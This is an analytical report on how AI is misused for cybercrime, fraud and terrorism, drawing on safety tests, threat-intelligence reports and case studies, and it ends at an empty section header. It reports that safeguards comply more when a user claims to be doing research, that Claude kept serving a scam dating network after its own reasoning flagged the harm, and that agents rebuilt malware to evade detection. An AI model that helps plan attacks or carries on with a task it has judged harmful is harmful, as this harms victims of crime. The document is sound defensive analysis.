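A broader but shallower test in March 2026 found similar failures. CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds on ten chatbots and collected 720 responses across 18 violent scenarios. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*, eight of the ten helped to plan attacks, and Perplexity and Meta AI did so almost every time. The four failures GAO found were therefore probably not due to chance. GAO's *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025), published before either test, had already concluded that no generative AI system was immune to misuse.

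### The Tech Against Terrorism pilot

GAO tested four chatbots in depth. In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that counters terrorists' use of the internet, reported a pilot that tested many more models in less depth. It graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed. Each prompt asked for help with some terrorist activity and got one answer, with no follow-up and no second attempt after a refusal.

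About a third of the responses gave what the graders considered real uplift towards making a weapon or planning a mass-casualty attack. To judge this, the organisation had an AI agent run equivalent web searches to estimate what a competent person might find in a similar time, then compared the results with the model's answer. This is a better baseline than GAO had, but it still compares two texts rather than measuring what anybody could do with them.

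The testers also varied the stated reason for each request. Models complied 17% of the time when the user openly intended harm and 42% of the time when the user claimed to be doing research, although the technical content was the same. Most of these safeguards therefore depend heavily on the user's stated purpose, which a provider can't check. This is hard to fix because real researchers ask similar questions, and a model that refused all of them would be much less useful.

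The models refused outright in 57% of cases. In another 15% they began with a refusal or a warning but then supplied the content, which a careless grader might count as a refusal. Safeguards worked best on topics where developers had presumably expected misuse. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about avoiding detection, planning with AI agents and running autonomous operations.

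Tech Against Terrorism calls its figures a lower bound because real users can keep trying. That is fair for any single model, but the average across models could overstate what a typical user would encounter, because it gives a small model that few people use the same weight as ChatGPT.

The sample also included two models whose safeguards third parties had already removed, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests. They explain little of the result, since leaving them out would raise the refusal rate only from 57% to about 61%, assuming every model answered the same number of prompts.

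Tech Against Terrorism's pilot covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on the organisation's list. The organisation also has an interest in the outcome, because it argues that specialists in particular harms should build tests like this one and that developers should have to take them, which would make its work more important. None of this makes the figures wrong, but other graders might set a different threshold for "real uplift". The gap between 17% and 42% is more reliable than the headline figure of one third, because the same graders judged the same requests under both descriptions.

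The safest models in the pilot were Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, with China's MiniMax close behind. An open-weight model, as released, can therefore refuse as reliably as a hosted one.

### How quickly capable models spread

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, began offering Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026. Two government testing bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), examined the model's ability to attack computers before its weights were released. Moonshot released them under a custom licence, according to TechInformed.

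The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) rests mainly on two tests. The first measured how far a model could get towards turning each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome into a working attack. The second used a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

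| Test | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed US models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws on which the model could run any code it liked, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

Kimi K3 was clearly behind, but it clearly outperformed GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at this kind of work a month earlier and reached step 11 on average. Clark (2026) reports in the newsletter *Import AI 465* that a separate UK AISI analysis found that the gap in cyber capability between open and closed models had shrunk during 2026.

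The closed models' lead is probably smaller for a criminal than the table shows. The testers switched off those models' outer safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but the public gets the models with the safeguards on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so a criminal can use nearly all of its capabilities. The size of the remaining lead depends on how well the closed models' safeguards work, which these tests did not measure.

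The model's one complete attack in ten attempts also came under favourable conditions. The testers gave it initial access to the network, and the network's builders had deliberately left a path through it. Nobody was defending the network, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself once somebody directs it and gives it access. Many small firms have systems like these, though an attacker would still have to find a way in.

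Price determines how many people can use a capability once it exists. In September 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark (a standard test of AI) has fallen about 13-fold a year. The estimate is based on the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, answering 75% of the questions correctly on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question.

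Roodman and Bye found that the price of a new level of AI performance falls about 75-fold a year at first, but only about fivefold a year two years later. It also falls faster for mathematics than for games. An earlier study, *The Price of Progress* (2025), estimated the overall decline at five- to tenfold a year.

Even the slower estimates have AI prices falling quickly. If running a team of AI agents against a company costs $10,000 today, the same work would cost about $60 in two years if prices fell 13-fold a year, and $400 if they fell fivefold. Neither figure is a forecast for crime, because the rates were measured on exam questions, which are a poor substitute for a long attack with failed attempts and human supervision. Cheaper AI should also make filters and monitoring cheaper to run.

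Lower prices make little difference to a lone attacker who wants a single attack plan and can start with a free account, as GAO's investigators did. Lower prices matter much more to a fraud gang or hacking group that wants to run agents against thousands of targets at once.

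## What AI has changed in cybercrime and fraud

Large hacking and fraud operations take a lot of labour. People have to pick the victims, break into their computers or win their trust, sort through what they obtain and press for payment. AI can speed up this work, increase its scale by letting one operator handle more victims, and give people the skill to do jobs that used to be beyond them.

### An attack on a company

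Choosing targets depends mostly on how many candidates a criminal can search. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a French-speaking criminal who downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and searched them for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside. An ordinary scanning program did the searching, so AI probably mattered more for building and running the system around it. Anthropic suspects this person worked with ShinyHunters, a collective that steals companies' data and demands money not to publish it.

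Breaking into a system often takes no special skill. Most of the suspected ShinyHunters break-ins began with a stolen password or key, and the attackers benefited from testing many of them quickly. Finding a new software flaw does take skill, and AI has begun to supply some of that too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), which covers the last quarter of 2025, describes attackers who had become more productive at researching targets, deceiving people and writing malicious software.

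By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had for the first time identified criminals with a *zero-day* exploit that it believed AI had helped them develop. A zero-day exploit attacks a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and few criminals are able to develop one. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026), this one bypassed two-factor authentication in a popular program for managing computer systems. The criminals planned to use it against many targets at once, but their own errors probably disrupted the plan. Google told the vendor about the flaw, and a patch has since come out.

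AI seems to help attackers most once they are inside a company's network. Every network is different, and an intruder has to work out how it is laid out. An AI agent can examine an unfamiliar system, write the code it needs and try again when something fails. In one suspected ShinyHunters case, the attackers went from one stolen developer key to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Anthropic says that operators often didn't understand the systems they were stealing from and left the details to the AI. Companies with obscure systems used to get a little protection from them, but they can no longer count on it.

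Extortion has changed for reasons that have little to do with AI. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the EU police agency's yearly assessment of organised internet crime, reports that gangs rely less on locking a victim's files and more on threatening to publish them, because companies have got better at coping with lost data. To make the threat effective, a gang has to know what it has stolen, which can mean going through hundreds of gigabytes.

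In August 2025, a ransomware group called DragonForce began selling this as a service, including call scripts and draft letters, for a fee that can exceed 20% of the ransom. Europol doesn't say whether DragonForce uses AI for it. But the work is reading and writing, which language models do cheaply, so gangs seem to have little reason to keep paying a fifth of their ransoms for it.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) examines how far AI explains the trends in attacks between 2024 and 2025.

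| Activity | Trend | AI's part in the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing and deepfakes | Up | Very likely contributed |
| Theft of data and passwords | Up | Limited, and probably secondary to other causes |
| Development of attack tools | Up | Contributed, but probably secondary to other causes |

Phishing means using fake messages to trick people into handing over passwords or money. These ratings predate most of the cases here, but their order makes sense because AI had its clearest effect on phishing, which consists almost entirely of talking to people.

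### A scam, from first contact to payment

Europol reports that generative AI lets criminal networks outside the EU write personalised messages to people inside it, quickly and in enormous numbers. To avoid wasting staff time on people who will never pay, fraud centres increasingly use voice chatbots to talk to possible victims in bulk. The chatbots pass promising targets to a human, who may be reading a script written by AI.

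AI can also help scammers gain a victim's trust. The FBI's examples of AI in scams include fake social profiles, cloned voices, forged identity documents and videos of public figures or loved ones (KTVU, *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time*, 2026). Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. Fakes that combined video, audio and text were easier to spot.

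A network of more than 20 dating apps shows how much of this stage AI can automate. The China-based studio that ran it advertised the apps as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas in conversation with at least 25,000 people. Claude sent about 2.36 million messages for them. Sending that many by hand would have taken about 350 people working eight hours every day, at one message a minute. Users had to buy coins to keep messaging, so the studio was selling conversation that AI produced at very low cost.

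The studio still needed real people because Claude could not make a live video call or follow somebody back on social media. It hired gig workers and mixed their profiles in with the fake ones, about one worker for every three AI personas. Another AI model suggested replies for the workers to tap.

Anthropic's safeguards performed poorly here. The studio's instructions looked like those for an ordinary role-play app, and the model stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. In a few exchanges, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or distress, the model continued even though it had identified the harm in its written reasoning.

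AI helps criminals least with collecting and moving the money. Documents forged with AI may help a gang open accounts, but in most scams the victim still has to send the money, the bank has to let it through, and the gang has to move it somewhere the police can't reach. Europol's account of that last step is mostly about cryptocurrency, exchanges in countries with lax rules, and online banks that sign up customers quickly.

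### What Anthropic's cases can show

The September report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The users behind it included suspected state-sponsored groups, criminals after money, commercial spyware vendors, state propaganda institutions and politically motivated individuals. Besides hacking and scams, the company looked at influence operations, surveillance, biology, conventional weapons and attempts to copy its models.

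Anthropic defines uplift as the extra harm that AI made possible, and looks for it in speed, scale and depth. Depth roughly means how far the attackers get into a victim's systems and data. The criminal cases have plenty of all three:

- After breaching one software provider, a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers. The affiliate also took more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, from over 40 companies, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work.
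- A Russian-speaking criminal stole about 26 gigabytes from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. A later campaign from the same infrastructure attacked around thirty AI companies in about four days, in the hope of reaching an unreleased Claude model. Every attempt to reach the model failed.
- One French-speaking activist went after 42 European political parties, media outlets and related organisations, and got into at least 14. The activist then built a searchable site where anyone could look up people affiliated with the targeted political movement.

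These numbers describe what happened with AI, and nobody knows what the same people would have done without it. ShinyHunters affiliates reached systems at an airline with tens of millions of passenger records, but the group may not have needed AI to operate at that scale. Europol describes a ShinyHunters campaign from May 2025 that stole more than a billion customer records by tricking employees into connecting a malicious app, and doesn't mention AI as the cause. The activist is better evidence that AI increased what a person could do, because one person did the work of a small team of programmers and hackers, although a very talented loner might have managed some of it before.

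Anthropic also says that these cases are not typical; it picked the most notable and novel ones. It sees only its own platform, and it has an interest in looking vigilant about abuse of its products. Anthropic also analysed a broader set of 832 accounts that it banned for hacking-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), 67.3% of these accounts had used AI to make attack tools such as malware.

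In that analysis, the dangerous users stood out for orchestration, meaning how well they got AI to run many steps of an attack together, and no longer for technical skill. The sample includes only people who got caught, so it can't show how common such misuse is and probably leaves out the most careful criminals.

### Can AI run a long attack alone?

In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems could not yet carry out attacks autonomously, and that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack in the real world. The nearest case came from an AI developer, which reported in November 2025 that attackers had automated 80–90% of an intrusion and stepped in only at critical decisions. Models could not carry out whole attacks alone because they ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what they had already done and could not recover from simple errors.

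Five months later, the security company Sysdig reported what it considers the first ransomware operation that a language model carried out from start to finish. Sysdig calls the operator JadePuffer. The agent got in through a known flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, then collected passwords, took over a database, encrypted data and left a ransom note.

The Next Web's *An AI agent just ran a full ransomware attack* (2026) reports that the agent diagnosed a failed login in 31 seconds. Small errors like this had stopped earlier models. But the agent bungled the extortion by never saving the decryption key, so the victim lost the data and nobody could have restored it, even if the victim had paid.

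The description of the ransomware as "fully agentic" is also somewhat overstated. CyberScoop notes that the agent didn't accomplish every step, and ITPro's *It's a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading* points out that the operation still needed human involvement. In Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*, the analyst Aaron Walton complains that second-hand reports focus on the language model and overlook the person using it.

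Walton has a point. A later attack by the same operator encrypted AI models and their training data. The AI-generated summary in *Autonomous AI Agent Launches Ransomware Attacks to Destroy AI Models* (OECD, 2026), an entry in an AI incident monitor, calls JadePuffer itself "an autonomous AI agent".

Even so, the February judgement about capability is now out of date. Anthropic describes operations in which groups of agents broke into several victims' systems in parallel and stole data, working for hours or days with minimal supervision. The two best closed models usually completed the simulated network attack in the Kimi K3 tests, and OpenAI's agents got into real systems at Hugging Face.

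Criminals have mostly kept a few decisions for themselves rather than leaving them to AI, chiefly whom to attack, which results matter and how to turn them into money, and they may simply prefer to. In several of the most serious break-ins in Anthropic's report, a person directed every step, so a more autonomous attack isn't necessarily more serious.

Europol's position on AI that can plan and act by itself is less clear. One chapter of its assessment calls such AI a "developing driver" for crime, while the closing pages state that cybercriminals have already begun to use it for entire criminal workflows. The assessment came out on 28 April 2026 and, as Riehle (2026) notes in *IOCTA 2026*, analyses developments in 2025. It relies mainly on qualitative information from major investigations, so it can show what police have come across but not how often it happens.

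### How much of the money is down to AI

Victims reported losses of $20.877 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, 26% more than the year before. Fraud made up 85% of that, according to Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026). The FBI also counted, for the first time, the complaints that mention AI, which are more direct evidence of AI's role than total losses are. PPC Land reports those figures alongside the totals, and iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* gives the figures for investment scams.

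| Reported to the FBI for 2025 | All complaints | AI-linked | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2% |
| Losses | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4% |
| Losses to investment scams | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |

Total losses rose by about $4.3 billion in a year. Even if AI had caused all of the $893 million in losses, and none of them had existed the year before, AI would account for only about a fifth of the rise.

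The true share could be much higher, and the FBI says that the AI figures may be too low. Victims can report a cloned voice only if they realise it was cloned, and someone who lost their savings to a friendly stranger online may never learn whether a person or a model wrote the messages.

The figure could also overstate what AI caused. Investment and romance scams were already effective before chatbots, and some of these victims would have lost their money to a scammer who didn't use AI. The average loss in an AI-linked complaint is about $40,000, roughly twice the overall average. About 70% of AI-linked losses come from investment scams, which tend to be expensive with or without AI, so the higher average doesn't show that AI makes scams twice as effective.

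People lose far more money to deception than to hacking, going by the losses reported to the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Investment scams top its list of the ten costliest crimes, followed by business email compromise, in which fraudsters impersonate executives or suppliers, at $3 billion. Ransomware isn't on the list, so its reported losses were below the tenth entry's $282 million. The real gap is probably smaller, because companies may well hide ransom payments from the police. Still, these figures suggest that an AI that is good at conversation could do more financial damage than one that is good at hacking.

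Incident counts don't settle the matter either. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) charts media reports of AI incidents through August 2026 and shows an overall rise. That rise must reflect both more crime involving AI and more journalists looking for AI in ordinary crime.

### Do defenders gain as much?

Software makers have an advantage over attackers in the search for flaws, because they can check their own code before anyone else sees it and fix a flaw once for every customer. At a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in real software, as well as others that nobody had planted. Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw in a widely used database engine. Bengio and colleagues also mention that AI could rewrite large bodies of code more securely, which would remove many flaws before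 anyone had to look for them.

A software patch protects only the people who install it, and publishing it helps attackers find the flaw it fixes. Suppose attackers need 30 days to turn a new patch into a working attack, and a company installs patches after 20 days. The company is safe because it installs the patch before the attack is ready. If AI cuts the attackers' time to two days, the same company is open to attack for 18 days with every patch. AI could also help the vendor write the patch sooner, but that wouldn't shorten the 18 days. If AI finds more flaws, there will be more patches and more of these gaps.

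Many owners take far longer than 20 days. In late June 2026, JadePuffer got in through a Langflow flaw whose catalogue number dates from 2025. Old and neglected devices, such as forgotten routers, are a worse problem, and their owners are unlikely to protect them with AI security agents. Europol describes how criminals route their traffic through people's home equipment. It says a device that the police have cleaned up often still has the flaw that let the criminals in, so another gang can take it over.

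Installing patches in a hurry carries its own risks. In November 2026, a run of technology outages hit large American companies and government agencies. The Associated Press reported that officials and the companies had no evidence that a cyberattack was the cause. The US director of national intelligence blamed the National Security Agency's outage on the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. A hospital or an airline that has seen a patch bring down its systems has a sensible reason to wait before installing the next one, but the delay gives attackers more time to exploit the flaws.

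Mistakes also do more harm to defenders than to attackers. When JadePuffer's agent lost the decryption key, the operator could try again somewhere else. If a hospital's security agent made the same mistake with patient records, it would be disastrous. Bengio and colleagues point out that defenders in critical sectors have no standard way to check whether an AI tool is reliable enough to use, while attackers don't need one.

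AI has also weakened a common defence. Security products often recognise malware by features of known samples, so each new detection forces attackers to spend time rebuilding their tools. A Russian espionage group described in Anthropic's report had AI agents watch for detections and rebuild the malware until the products no longer caught it. Anthropic says that, at least in theory, capable attackers can now do this faster than defenders can respond. Criminals could copy the method. Defences that look for suspicious behaviour, such as an account suddenly exporting every mailbox, should hold up better, because new code doesn't change what the thief is trying to do.

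The defence against a scam is often one person with a phone. In a study that Bengio and colleagues cite, warning labels raised people's accuracy at spotting AI-generated videos from 10.7% to 21.6%, so most people still failed. Deepfake detection software did about 50% worse on real-world fakes than on the usual test sets.

For now, attackers probably gain more from AI than defenders do where the defenders are slow or poorly staffed. A large software company that searches its own code and updates its customers' software automatically may well gain more than its attackers. The balance could shift towards defenders over several years if vendors fix the easy flaws, but owners of old equipment would benefit little until they replaced it.

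### Cheaper crime or new crime?

Anthropic's own report contains most of the case for doubting that AI has fundamentally changed cybercrime. The company says that the attacks were familiar ones, involving stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, and that none depended on an entirely new technique. Mishcon de Reya makes the same observation about JadePuffer, and Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI had mostly sped up or scaled existing methods.

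The growth of fraud has other good explanations, including SIM farms, which are banks of devices that hold large numbers of phone cards. In October 2025 police arrested seven Latvians who had run a farm with at least 1,200 devices and 40,000 cards. Criminals used the service to create more than 49 million online accounts. Europol thinks most online fraud operations now rely on such farms. If it is right, rules on buying phone cards in bulk might prevent more scams than adding another filter to a chatbot.

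This is strong evidence that AI has not invented new kinds of crime, but weaker evidence that it has not made crime worse, because old techniques can claim many more victims when they become cheaper to use. If an attack on a small firm costs a gang $3,000 in labour and brings in $2,000 on average, the gang leaves the firm alone. If AI cuts the cost to $300, the firm becomes a target, along with every other firm that would yield more than $300. Anthropic expects this effect because AI lowers the cost of an attack and leaves the payoff about the same.

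How much AI increases cybercrime depends on the steps it hasn't made easier. A gang that breaks into ten times as many firms still has to negotiate with them, collect the money and launder it. If those steps are the bottleneck, easier break-ins will produce a lot of stolen data but not much more income.

A series of successful zero-day attacks by ordinary criminals would show that AI has done more than cut costs. So far, Google has reported one such attack, which probably failed. A clear rise in attacks on firms once too small to interest criminals would also be evidence, as would more convictions of people with no technical background for attacks that used to need a team. On fraud, investigators could record whether a scam used AI, since the victim often can't tell. Police who seize a fraud centre's records could also compare its takings per worker before and after it adopted AI, which would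 come much closer to measuring uplift than counting incidents or complaints.

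## Terrorism and other targeted violence

Terrorists mostly use simple weapons. Guns and several types of bomb accounted for over 80% of attacks in the last decade, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a July 2026 brief by Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Attackers who use these weapons don't need AI to invent new ones. But many attacks fail because the attacker panics, builds the bomb badly or gets the logistics wrong, and good advice from a chatbot might prevent some of those failures. A chatbot could also help pick a target or encourage someone who is wavering, and AI software could eventually steer the weapon itself.

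### The recorded cases

Tech Against Terrorism, which ran the 27-model pilot, also keeps a tracker of mass violence, terrorism and extremist violence where somebody used AI as an "operational assistant". As of July, the tracker listed more than 30 public cases, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths, according to *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026), a notice from the German crime-prevention organisation Deutscher Präventionstag.

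That definition includes killers with no political cause. The ICCT's count of at least eleven plots uses a narrower definition and covers fewer places, so the two totals are compatible. *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025* (Broekaert and Webber, 2025) had reported a sharp rise by December 2025.

A total of deaths linked to AI can include deaths that AI did not cause. A gunman who kills ten people after asking a chatbot when a building opens would add ten deaths to the total, if the question counts as assistance, and so would a bomber who kills ten people with a device he could not have built without the chatbot's help. So many people use AI that some killers would be among them even if it gave them no advantage. If 200 people plan attacks in a year and 40% of them use chatbots, the same share as in the general population, police who search every phone will find chat logs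 in 80 cases. That number will grow as more people use chatbots and as detectives check for chat logs more often.

The evidence is also much firmer in some cases than in others:

| Case | Reported use of AI | Basis for the report |
|---|---|---|
| Windsor Castle, December 2021 | Jaswant Singh Chail discussed a plan to kill Queen Elizabeth with a chatbot "girlfriend" | A case that ended in a treason conviction |
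| Las Vegas, January 2025 | The Cybertruck bomber used ChatGPT to help build the device | Police statement |
| Delhi, November 2025 | The main accused used ChatGPT and YouTube to learn how to make a bomb | Charge sheet, as reported |
| Canada, February 2026 | A school shooter consulted ChatGPT before the attack | Allegation |

India's National Investigation Agency filed the Delhi charge sheet in May 2026. According to CSIS, it concerns a man linked to al-Qaeda's branch in the Indian subcontinent. The charge sheet, which is the prosecution's account, mentions YouTube alongside ChatGPT, so he might have learned enough from videos even if ChatGPT had refused to answer.

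An article by Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin in CTC Sentinel (2026), the journal of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, describes the Windsor case, in which Chail arrived at the castle on Christmas Day with a crossbow. Police had no chatbot instructions to worry about, since he did not need any to use a crossbow. The important question is whether his conversations with a chatbot called "Sarai" made him more likely to go.

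### Boko Haram's advisers

The most detailed evidence on planning comes from 57 face-to-face interviews that Antonia Juelich, a researcher at Cambridge, held with 27 former members of the two main factions of Boko Haram, an insurgency in north-east Nigeria. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that both factions used AI for weapons support, tactical planning, security and reviews after missions. The tools included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek.

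Few people expected this. In June 2025, GNET (2025), a research network on extremism and technology, was still calling African terrorist groups' use of AI "emerging, with little sophistication", and gave edited videos and messages as its example. France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) explains that researchers had mostly relied on traces in internet forums and Telegram groups. Terrorist groups want outsiders to see only their propaganda, so it's not surprising that researchers found little else.

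In eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks*, a former fighter recalled that foreign trainers gathered "the top people in a room" and demonstrated a chatbot on a projector. Juelich told AFP that the groups had dedicated AI units. In Vision of Humanity's *Terror groups are using Frontier AI to improve their tactical planning*, another former fighter said the group had learned from AI-assisted analysis to send out smaller and better-coordinated units.

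The interviews are strong evidence that Boko Haram used AI and weaker evidence that it fought better as a result. Former members may credit a chatbot with a lesson they would have learned from heavy losses anyway. The factions also benefited from fighting each other less and from Niger's withdrawal from the joint force against them. On the other hand, *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026, so the fighters were describing models much weaker than today's.

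The study is still strong evidence against the view, which had seemed reasonable two months earlier, that jihadis did not appear to be using generative AI because they had no operational need for it. The CTC Sentinel article cited unpublished work by the scholar Thomas Hegghammer for this view, and also noted that only 13% of people in Chad are online. Boko Haram fights around Lake Chad, but poor coverage doesn't seem to have stopped it from using AI, presumably because a unit needs only one member with a connection.

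The article is more convincing about how terrorists choose targets. A chatbot can gather information about a guarded site faster than someone reading official web pages, but terrorists have scouted targets from their laptops for years. Models also produce false information, and an error like the misplaced roads in one of GAO's plans could ruin an attack if nobody checked the plan.

### Encouragement and propaganda

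People have usually entered extremist movements through friends, relatives, congregations or a persuasive recruiter. CSIS thinks a chatbot could take over part of the recruiter's role, because it can answer doubts, validate grievances and keep a lonely person engaged for months. The CSIS brief calls this perhaps the most socially significant effect of AI on terrorism. An extremist group could build such a chatbot from an open-weight model, or an isolated person could steer an ordinary companion app into playing the same role.

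The CTC Sentinel article describes radicalisation as a messy social process that nobody has yet shown how to automate. Communication researchers long ago abandoned the "magic bullet" theory, which held that messages directly change what audiences think. People ignore most of what they see and judge the rest by what they already believe and whom they know. Fears that political advertisers could sway whole populations with individually tailored messages turned out to be overblown.

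This argument is stronger for posters and videos than for companion chatbots. Unlike a broadcast, a chatbot can respond to objections. If people filter messages through their relationships, a chatbot that someone treats as a girlfriend may do some of that filtering. There is hardly any direct evidence either way. Chail told Sarai about a plan, so his intention may well have come before the chatbot's encouragement. Investigators could learn more by placing an attacker's chat logs on a timeline with the other evidence and checking whether purchases and reconnaissance began before the encouragement.

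Terrorist groups' supporters' use of AI for propaganda is well documented. According to Broekaert and Clarke, Islamic State supporters began experimenting with AI in about 2023, when they posted AI-generated images. After the group's attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, a supporter circulated a news bulletin with an AI-generated presenter. The bulletin started an argument over whether Muslims were allowed to use a tool that unbelievers had trained. Later videos blurred the presenter's face, apparently to respect a ban on imitating God's living creations.

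In June 2025 a magazine from the group's Afghan branch declared the use of AI a personal religious duty, then retracted the declaration as a mistake. A detection tool classified one passage urging readers to adopt AI as entirely AI-generated. One permissible use the magazine suggested was planning a modest-fashion business.

Terrorist groups can use AI to make more propaganda, in more languages and with fewer people. It is doubtful that this wins them more recruits, because everybody else can make more content too and audiences have no more time to look at it. False material probably matters more in the hours after an attack, when people are frightened and facts are scarce. CREST, a British centre for security research, describes how people used AI to produce xenophobic songs after the 2024 stabbings in Southport, England. One had the lyric "hunt them down somehow". The likely harm from such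 a song is a riot, and the rioters may have no connection to any terrorist group.

### Better ordinary attackers and imprecise drones

In *AI and the New Blueprint of Terrorism*, Brian Fishman (2026) argues that the security debate pays too much attention to superintelligence and plagues and too little to ordinary attackers. Fishman directed research at the Combating Terrorism Center and later led Facebook's work against terrorists and other dangerous groups. He has a disclosed commercial interest as co-founder of Cinder, which sells safety infrastructure to AI developers. He recommends that firms hosting open-weight models build teams to track abuse, and those firms would be natural customers for Cinder.

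He argues by analogy with programming, where AI has made strong teams extraordinary but has also made mediocre engineers good and let people who can't program build software. He expects something similar in violence. Terrorism has always relied on limited attacks having large political effects, so AI can be dangerous without raising the number of deaths per attack, just as the AK-47 changed the world without being a weapon of mass destruction.

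Fishman is most specific about drones. A weapon that selects its own targets may hit the wrong thing or waste an expensive system, and its mistakes have political and moral consequences for its owner. These drawbacks restrain armies but matter much less to a group that uses cheap munitions against civilians. Existing open vision models can run on simple devices, and he thinks they could already sort vehicles by size or people by appearance. That might be enough for an attacker who regards everyone of a certain kind as a target, though it would be nearly useless against soldiers who hide and jam signals.

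Small groups have had drones for a decade. The Islamic State used them to drop explosives, observe battles and film propaganda, and Broekaert and Clarke note that it built this programme without a state sponsor. Lashkar-e-Taiba, a Pakistan-based group, used a drone in 2023 to drop one of its members into Punjab. Boko Haram's fighters asked chatbots how to improve explosives that drones carry. None of these examples involves a drone choosing whom to attack. Fishman considers terrorist attacks with autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons inevitable, though he concedes that such weapons are a work in progress even in Ukraine. He wrote most of the article in late 2024 and expected the attacks within a few years.

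He has seen a similar delay before. In 2007 he and his colleagues wondered why al-Qaeda was ignoring social media, and three years later the group was adopting it in earnest. That is a reason not to read too much into a quiet period, though an autonomous drone is much harder to set up than a social media account.

CSIS expects AI's effect on terrorism to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Terrorist groups are short of money and under constant pressure, and a failed experiment can expose the whole network, so they have reasons to stay with simple weapons. Even Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, has said that terrorists use AI "to accelerate existing activities rather than revolutionise their operational capabilities", according to Thred.

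Groups with supporters also have a reason to care whom they kill. CSIS makes this point about biological weapons, and it applies less strongly to a drone that can't tell a sympathiser from an enemy. It doesn't apply to people the FBI calls "nihilistic violent extremists", who want society to collapse and have no supporters to lose. They would be the most willing to use an indiscriminate drone, though a loner would probably find one harder to build than an organised group would.

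The two sides agree more than their wording suggests. CSIS forecasts "a modest increase in the competence of lower-level actors", and Fishman makes the same main point in stronger terms. When Byman introduced Juelich's article in December as its editor, he wrote that Boko Haram had used AI to make itself "more deadly". The two sides disagree mainly about how many attacks fail because the attackers lack knowledge.

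Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, another Washington think tank, believes many do. He compares pairs of attacks in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious*. The Boston Marathon bombing killed 5 people by his count, and the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168. The San Bernardino shooting killed 14, and the Paris attacks killed 130. He attributes the gaps largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI can help with.

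The bombings support his argument better than the shootings do. The Oklahoma City bombers had military training and manuals, while the Boston bombers worked from an al-Qaeda magazine. In the shootings, the number of attackers also differed. A married couple carried out the San Bernardino attack, and several teams of trained men carried out the one in Paris. A chatbot can improve a couple's plan, but it can't give them more gunmen. It also can't do much for an attacker who freezes, and CSIS lists stress among the common reasons attacks fail.

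Overstating the danger also does harm. The CTC Sentinel article notes that fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction helped to justify the invasion of Iraq in 2003. In 2009 President Obama warned of terrorist cyberattacks, yet nobody has confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation. Meanwhile, terrorists were turning to knives and vehicles. That history supports Fishman's priorities over a focus on more spectacular threats, even though the article is sceptical of AI threats in general.

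### The Belfer Center's pre-mortem

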